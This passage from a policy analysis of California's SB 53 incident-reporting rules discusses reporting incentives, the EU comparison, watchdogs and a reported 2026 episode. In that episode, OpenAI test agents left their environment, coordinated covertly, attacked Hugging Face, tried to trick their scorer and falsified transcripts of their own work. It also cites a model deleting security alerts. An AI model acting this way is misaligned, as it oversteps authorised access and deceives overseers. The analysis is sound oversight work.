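Under the July bill, developers would have published these assessments on their websites. Senator Wiener later told legislators that companies would instead send them confidentially to OES, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. There is a fair argument for the change, since a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do and how its safeguards might fail would interest thieves and competitors. Companies may also be more candid in private. But outside experts who could have spotted a weak assessment will not see it.

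The summaries are more secret than the incident reports. OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public records exemption covers them too. The clause that lets OES share incident reports and employees' reports with other agencies doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether OES could show one to the Attorney General on its own initiative, even if it seemed to reveal a breach. The annual report covers only incidents, so the public may never see even an anonymised version of a summary.

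### What OES cannot do

Under SB 53, OES can do little beyond reading these documents. It can't demand a missing report, inspect a model, order a company to stop using one, or take a developer to court. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to send a required document, but he may need OES to tell him that it never arrived.

OES can't widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because SB 53 lets it adopt regulations only to designate equivalent federal rules. Changing the definition would take a new statute. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations must cover which models and companies the law applies to, but they don't have to cover which incidents companies must report.

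The office sees the material largely as intelligence about threats. Snow told the August hearing that the internal-use summaries would help the cybersecurity centre identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. That is a sensible use, but different from checking whether a company is keeping its promises.

Seven months after the law took effect, OES was still writing its standard procedures for responding to serious reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any. He replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had not met the reporting threshold, but he did not say how many reports the portal had received. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a working portal had received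 no reports, outsiders could not tell whether there had been no incidents or companies had hidden them.

### When a company has reason to report on itself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two economists of law, set out the basic condition for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Somebody who cares only about cost will report if:

r ≤ p × s

A company reports if the cost of reporting (r) is no more than the penalty for concealment (s) multiplied by the probability that the authorities would otherwise find out (p).

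In the model, r is a reduced fine for people who confess. A factory that has dumped chemicals in a river might face a $1 million fine and a 25% chance of being caught, so it expects to pay $250,000. If the regulator offers to charge anyone who confesses slightly less than $250,000, the factory will confess. Dumping remains almost as expensive as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The regulator no longer has to investigate the factories that confess, and factories that dislike risk can pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

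SB 53 fines large developers for hiding an incident, but not for the incident alone. Reporting one therefore mostly means paying lawyers, using engineers' time and dealing with any trouble the report brings. The table shows the most a large developer would spend on reporting to avoid a single maximum fine of $1 million. The probabilities are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

| Probability of detection | Expected penalty for concealment |
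|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 |

If preparing a report costs $200,000, the company should report when the chance of detection is at least 20%, assuming that the Attorney General would win and the court would impose the maximum penalty. If the company thinks there is only a 40% chance that a court would agree the incident was reportable, the expected penalty is $200,000 even with a 50% chance of detection.

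A report can also reveal another offence. Suppose the technician was injured because the developer skipped a check promised in its framework, and that this breach carries its own $1 million fine. If it reports, it will certainly pay that fine. If it conceals the incident and the state finds out, it will pay $2 million, half for the skipped check and half for the missing report. It should report only if:

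$1 million ≤ p × $2 million, or p ≥ 50%

The state could encourage companies to confess by seeking lower penalties from those that do. If the Attorney General sought only $500,000 for the skipped check from companies that reported promptly, the required probability would fall to 25%. SB 53 allows this because it ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, but it doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for companies that report.

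SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 itself doesn't fine them for failing to report. Any cost of reporting, however small, is therefore more than the fine they would avoid.

Companies consider more than money when deciding whether to disclose an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicly disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, and Snow told legislators they had done so voluntarily. A company may disclose an incident because its staff think it should, or because customers will forgive an accident more easily than a cover-up. Confidentiality also encourages reporting by limiting the damage that a report to OES can do to the company's reputation.

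When a model hurts somebody outside the company, the victim may already know, and hospitals, police and lawyers may investigate. Detection is likely, so the company has good reason to report first. A model that deceives its developer and disables its monitoring may leave no outside victim, and nobody outside the company may ever find out unless an employee speaks up. The fine therefore gives companies the least reason to report deception, the only category of incident whose reports could warn the state before anyone gets hurt.

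Kaplow and Shavell's scheme has the same limitation. It can save a regulator money on the firms that confess, but only if the regulator is still likely to catch those that don't. OES has no inspectors, so the threat of detection has to come from employees, victims and outside researchers.

### Near misses in aviation

American aviation has a reporting system for events in which nobody was hurt. In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood their instructions while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

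The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, had first tried collecting such reports itself. People were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so it brought in NASA.

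The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation if she sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, r can fall below zero, because a pilot who reports is better off than one who keeps quiet, even if the chance of detection is small.

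SB 53 copies part of this design. OES, like NASA, can't punish the people who report to it. But the Attorney General can use an incident report as evidence, and the reporting duty leaves out most near misses. If an agent escapes from a test environment, reaches a hospital's network and stops before it does any damage, the developer has no duty to tell OES unless the agent's behaviour fits the deception category, even though every other developer needs to know about the incident.

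A near-miss system for AI would be harder to run. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but a description of an unusual AI model might identify the company, since there are only a handful. Immunity is also more troubling for a company that skimped on safety to save money than for a tired pilot who misheard an instruction. The aviation rules partly address this by excluding deliberate violations, and an AI version would need the same exclusion. It would also need to be clear that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people chose not to report.

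### Too many reports in banking

Large penalties for failing to report can make the reports less useful. American banks must file a report with the government when they suspect a customer of laundering money, and they can face heavy fines for missing a case. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions they don't find very suspicious. The government then gets more reports but less information, because the banks no longer single out the transactions that matter.

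Suppose a bank handles 1,000 unusual transactions, ten of which involve money laundering, and investigators have time to examine 50. If the bank reports the 50 it finds most suspicious, and eight of those involve laundering, the investigators will find eight. If it reports all 1,000 to protect itself, the reports will include all ten, but investigators who pick 50 at random will find an average of 0.5.

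Takáts found the American evidence consistent with his model. He proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would discourage them from reporting things they considered harmless.

SB 53 is unlikely to cause excessive reporting at present because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, covers few companies, and sets a $1 million fine, which is small for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Excessive reporting would become more likely if the legislature required companies to report every possible escape from a test environment and also raised the penalty.

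Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. If cautious lawyers had reported 1% of those logs as suspicious, OES would have had to search 1,410 reports for the three that mattered. A better rule would require reports only of events that a company can confirm before it reports them, such as a model reaching a system that its developer had not authorised it to use.

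### How the European duty compares

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can involve one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to help show compliance, adds deadlines for the first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories must also send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving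 it. They would therefore have to report a theft of weights within five days even if it harmed nobody, a case SB 53 leaves out.

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company facing a €15 million fine had a 10% chance of being caught concealing an incident, its expected fine would be €1.5 million, which is more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. A developer that sells its models in both the EU and California may therefore have a stronger financial reason to report an incident to EU regulators than to California's.

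## The Hugging Face attack as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment. They broke into some of Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and private code, and gained access to five customer datasets. No injuries were reported. By the end of August the public knew a great deal about the attack, but none of it came from a report that SB 53 required.

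### Who learned what from whom

Most of these dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the attack, announces it and says it has told law enforcement. It knows that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. |
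| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network. They see no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company. After comparing evidence, OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably the attackers. |
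| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack. |
| 10 August | Two committees of the California Assembly hold a hearing. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and took three more days to realise that the attacker was its own software.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the attack itself. OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said the company was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face published its notice. Both accounts may be partly right. The alert of 19 July concerned what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own network, which the technical report treats as separate from the attack. OpenAI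 then needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and it came across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

### What the invited investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The researchers could not read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

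The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a message board the agents had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve honestly.

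OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Mission Local points out that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew, so the public had only OpenAI's own account of that.

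METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that, when making judgement calls in drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything. But an investigator that depends on invitations has to consider how companies will react to what it publishes.

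### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the CalMatters transcript. He did not go through the definition of a critical safety incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the conditions as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. In that exchange, neither mentioned deception, the one category that doesn't require anyone to be harmed.

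Snow was right about compromised weights and loss of control, because nobody was hurt. One injury would have been enough for loss of control, although Bauer-Kahan had told the hearing that it must threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It therefore made no difference to either category that John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness, declined to give the attack a legal classification.

The attack probably wasn't a catastrophic harm either. It was the right kind of event, since the ways a catastrophe could happen under the law include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Even if a catastrophic risk can materialise with less harm than that, someone would have to show that this attack, by agents that were trying to pass a test, posed a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

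The best argument for reporting the attack is the evidence of deception. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete the transcripts of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified activity. The table compares the evidence with each part of the definition.

| What the definition requires | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | The agents falsified records of their own activity | They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and all the falsification METR saw was small in scale |
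| An attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Developers use these records to see what agents have done | The agents feared a check on their transcripts that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not actually set up |
| Behaviour outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test measured whether agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI says it did not intend what they did | Avoiding detection is part of hacking, so a hacking test might be expected to elicit it |
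| Materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" | OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, and later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure under the settings of its public products |

The last requirement is the most doubtful. Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a real company suggests a greater danger than most people had assumed, but the definition requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. A few falsified log entries might not do that, and a company's lawyers could reasonably decide either way.

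Snow's answer was defensible when he gave it, because METR did not publish the evidence of falsified transcripts until 16 days later, but it deserved reconsideration after that. In September, OES was still defending the narrow duty in comments to Mission Local. In December, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) called it unclear whether the attack had met the threshold.

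KQED's statement that the law excludes this kind of evaluation could matter only for deception. Even there, OpenAI's description of the test counts against the exclusion. The company wanted to know whether agents could exploit a particular flaw, and the agents defeated that purpose by getting the answer another way. Some of their earlier misbehaviour in May also happened during training, not during an evaluation.

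### The dispute over the threshold

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes", because a very serious cyberattack might still cost less than $1 billion. If an agent shut down a hospital chain's billing system and caused $300 million in losses without injuring a patient, SB 53 would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. Critics object that by the time an incident is bad enough to report, the state has lost its chance to prevent it.

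Defenders answer that the state should hear about the incidents that matter, not every security problem at an AI company. They can also point to the summer's voluntary disclosures, which Bauer-Kahan herself said were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She had good reason to think so, since the law requires only a short statement and a few other details, while OpenAI was preparing a full technical report.

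However, OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that companies will volunteer such information. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, told law enforcement and gathered evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because the company found three break-ins by searching its own test logs and notified the organisations affected. But OpenAI reportedly kept quiet for months about the German website its agents had hijacked in May. The Attorney General has since alleged that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

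If that count is right, it also weakens the worry about too many reports. OES could read 80 reports of confirmed losses of control.

Senator Wiener at first defended SB 53, telling KQED in July that it was still a strong law, though he didn't consider the work finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong, and that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

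He is probably right about SB 1047, which would have required reports even when no one was injured. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not increase that risk. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the Governor had signed SB 53, and that its design allowed for updates as threats changed.

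### If Hugging Face had not noticed

OpenAI might have discovered the attack anyway. Its staff found the stolen credentials while investigating the separate alert of 19 July, and would presumably still have contacted Hugging Face. But Hugging Face would have started searching its records a week after the agents had finished, and might not have worked out what they had done. Under OES's reading of SB 53, OpenAI would not have had to tell the state or Hugging Face.

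Without the news from Hugging Face, the public might not have heard about Anthropic's break-ins either. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the company reviewed its logs because of what had happened at OpenAI. An outside testing partner had left an internet connection open, and Anthropic's model entered three organisations' systems, treating them as part of the exercise.

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, too. It used AI to spot the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When the safety filters on commercial models blocked this work, its staff switched to a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. Few small organisations could do the same. California has more than 1,300 water districts, some very small, and Snow said OES was still trying to get them the cybersecurity help they need. A system that depends on victims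 to notice attacks will work best for technology companies, although an attack on a water supply could do far more harm.

Some victims in July did not discover the attack themselves. OpenAI said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the service owners directly.

Even the best-prepared victim can only report an attack after it has begun. OpenAI had information much earlier.

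### What earlier reports could have changed

OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before the attack. The next table shows when a report of each warning would have been due under SB 53's 15-day limit and under a 24-hour limit, if the law had required one.

| When OpenAI staff noticed | What they noticed | Due in 15 days | Due in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 10 June | 27 May |
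| 27 June | Agents probing OpenAI's internal network during a hacking test | 12 July | 28 June |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | 20 July | 6 July |
| 20 July | A probable link to the Hugging Face attack | 4 August | 21 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Only the May report would have been due before then under a 15-day limit, compared with the first three reports under a 24-hour limit. Lowering the threshold without shortening the deadline would therefore have achieved much less in this case.

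It is uncertain whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack. OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew far more than OES would have, advised that stopping was unnecessary. In response to the problem of 5 July, the company took the affected service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

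But a duty to report might have helped inside the company. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know in early July that the agents had a message board, or understand why their communication mattered. Somebody preparing a report for the state would have had reason to find out what the agents were doing and tell a senior colleague. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

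### Proposals to change the duty

Snow told the hearing that OES was still evaluating the thresholds and had briefed developers on their existing obligations. OES had announced no new interpretation by early December. In November, Ziosi and colleagues listed tasks California still had to complete, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI has proposed extending SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents that affect third parties (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might miss the warning of 5 July, when the known damage was inside OpenAI. Monitoring would also help the state only if developers had to report what they found. OpenAI has also called for clear federal rules on incident reporting that would apply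 only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), on 7 December. It would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's losses of control, and give developers 24 hours to report an incident. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour to tell an authority. The bill would also let OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

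These changes would address both the high threshold and the slow deadline. Whether the state would learn of events like that of 5 July depends on how AB 1 defines loss of control, particularly whether the definition requires agents to reach an outside company. A 24-hour report would also be tentative, and developers would need to correct it as they learned more. OpenAI explained its agents' motives the day after it linked them to the Hugging Face attack, and METR later revised that explanation.

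Guru raised another gap at the hearing. SB 53's incident definition covers only frontier models, and one of the models involved in Anthropic's break-ins was not a frontier model. Widening the definition of loss of control would not by itself require a developer to report a similar attack on a company by a smaller model.

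## How watchdogs check developers against their commitments

Outside groups rarely see what happens inside an AI company, but they can compare what it promised with what it publishes. Before SB 53, a group that caught a company breaking its own safety policy could do little more than embarrass the company, but now the group can also give the Attorney General initial evidence for a case.

### From a clause to a complaint

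A developer might promise in its framework to test every new model's ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it. The table shows how a watchdog might check that promise. The watchdog would rely mainly on the *system card*, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.

| Step | What the watchdog does | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a clause | Picks the promise to test before release | How the company's staff interpret the promise |
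| Gather evidence | Reads the system card, the release date and the framework's changelog | Unpublished tests, and how staff used the model before release |
| Compare | Finds that the model came out on 5 March and the card mentions no such test | Whether the company skipped the test or left it out of the card |
| Publish | Posts its finding and asks the company to respond | The documents behind the company's answer |
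| Complain | Writes to the Attorney General | Whether he opens an investigation |

A public accusation can be useful even when there is little evidence for it, because it may prompt a large developer to make a statement about its compliance, such as "we ran the test." SB 53 prohibits large developers from making such statements if they are materially false.

Promises about internal use are much harder to check than promises about public releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports. The paper still argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. However, this record deters a developer only if it expects false claims to be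 discovered.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". "High" is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches it if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

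Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The group said OpenAI had therefore probably broken SB 53.

The dispute concerns one row of a table in the framework. For models rated "high" in cybersecurity, that row requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Safeguards might include another AI system that monitors the model, or a rule that a human must approve the model's riskier actions.

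According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, a model that could get past OpenAI's controls might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company had recently realised that the framework's wording "is ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

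The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety. It would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

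### Which reading the text supports

The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as one limiting the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy there but did not.

OpenAI's best argument comes from the table's layout. The risks column describes two dangers: attackers using the model to hack on a larger scale, and a model getting past OpenAI's own controls. The misalignment safeguards are clearly meant for the second danger, which the table mentions only together with autonomy. A reader could reasonably conclude that a model without autonomy doesn't pose that danger and doesn't need those safeguards.

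But an appendix to the framework undermines that argument. It lists several claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI was therefore treating one way of meeting the requirement as a reason why the requirement didn't apply. This matters because, if the requirement applies, OpenAI must set out its evidence in a formal safeguards report, which an internal committee then reviews.

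OpenAI would have struggled to write that report. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also said that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks.

The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours. In one simulated attack, it found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the security alerts it had set off. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the gains it saw might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm.

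An outside reader had noticed the unclear wording ten months earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded in April 2025 that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. This helps OpenAI's case a little, because it suggests the company didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse the launch. But the reader's best guess matched the Midas Project's interpretation, and OpenAI had plenty of time to correct it.

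OpenAI might also have argued that the model never reached the "high" level, since it said in the card that it had no definitive evidence the model did and treated it as "high" as a precaution. But that defence would be awkward, because OpenAI also said in the card that the launch activated the safeguards associated with that level.

As worded, the clause required OpenAI to have at least a documented case that the model was safe for large-scale internal use, and the company's own card suggests that it had not made one. Proving a breach of SB 53 would take more evidence. The clause covers internal use, so the public release date reveals little, and outsiders don't know how widely staff were using the model. However, OpenAI reported in the card that it was running a large-scale system to monitor internal use of Codex, its coding agent, which suggests that many staff were using the model.

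The Attorney General would also have to show that in February the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. According to Nolan, the company disputed what the clause meant but did not claim that the document fell outside the law. If OpenAI honestly misread its own clause, the law's good-faith exemption might protect it from a claim that it made false statements, but not from a claim that it failed to follow the framework.

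### After the allegation

Johnston returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes him as saying that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". He also thought they had reached "critical", the highest danger level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

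He acknowledged that this was open to dispute. One way to reach "critical" is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. For a later model, Astra, OpenAI says that it monitors all agentic uses for misalignment, including during training and evaluation, and that its security staff can interrupt dangerous activity. The Midas Project had wanted something close to this in February, though the attack is a more likely reason for the change than the group's criticism.

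By then a different document counted under SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which identifies itself as the framework the law requires. It repeats the definitions of "high" and "critical" cyber capability almost word for word as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", but leaves out the disputed clause and the promise to halt development. It says instead that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, a commitment that is much harder for outsiders to check.

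The Preparedness Framework is still company policy, and OpenAI says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI broke the same clause today and the Midas Project found out, the Midas Project would have to argue that the new framework incorporates the old one, or that OpenAI had misled the public. The first argument has some support, because OpenAI states in the new framework that the two documents together describe its practices.

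By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the February allegation.

### Grading companies

Other watchdogs compare companies with one another. The best known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

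| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |

OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, missing the 2.3 cutoff for that grade by 0.02. If the seven reviewers count equally, a score 0.14 higher from one of them would have kept it at a C+. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is much more informative.

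A company can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the index covers matters that SB 53 doesn't, such as watermarks and military use, and gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Some of the index's advice is still relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper by its researchers, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. On openness about test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

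SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree on the order of the three companies they both put near the top, and both criticise OpenAI for not promising to alert anyone if a model reaches the "critical" level. SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, while the Future of Life Institute can give a failing grade to one that hasn't, such as the French developer Mistral.

The Midas Project checks whether companies keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies with "red lines" for their most dangerous models. After the February 2025 deadline, the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker showed that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to a press release published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).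 The tracker reached some officials, since the ITU, a United Nations agency, mentions it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Meta has since published a fuller framework, which helped raise its grade in the July 2026 index.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 itself against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It argues that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, but that good governance would require proof that they did it. None of these projects scores companies on their compliance with SB 53, and a company could do well on most of them while breaking a specific promise. The Midas Project's clause-by-clause method is the most useful to a prosecutor, but it covers only one promise at a time.

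### Commitments that companies weaken

A company can also change a promise before anyone catches the company breaking it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

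Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies tell their readers about such changes. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. It then checked whether each significant change appeared in the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The strict version of the measure is:

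silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all significant changes

The company's account clearly described 36% of significant changes, partly announced 34% and omitted 30%. A change is partly announced if the company mentions the subject but not what it changed or in which direction. Counting these changes as unannounced gives the strict rate of 64%.

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies made 70% of these changes silently or announced them only in part, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. We would not expect ordinary carelessness to produce this difference, so the pattern is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything.

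The study's coding is an obvious weakness. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round, and further AI runs checked it. The runs agreed closely with one another, but models from the same family could share the same mistakes. The only human coder was Zhu, who designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually and has released the data, so others can repeat the work.

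The index describes some revisions more favorably, crediting several companies with fuller frameworks and Google DeepMind with covering new risks such as manipulation. Both findings can be true, because a company might add a chapter on manipulation while changing "we will pause" to "we may pause". Zhu's figure for weakened commitments measures what happened to the earlier commitments.

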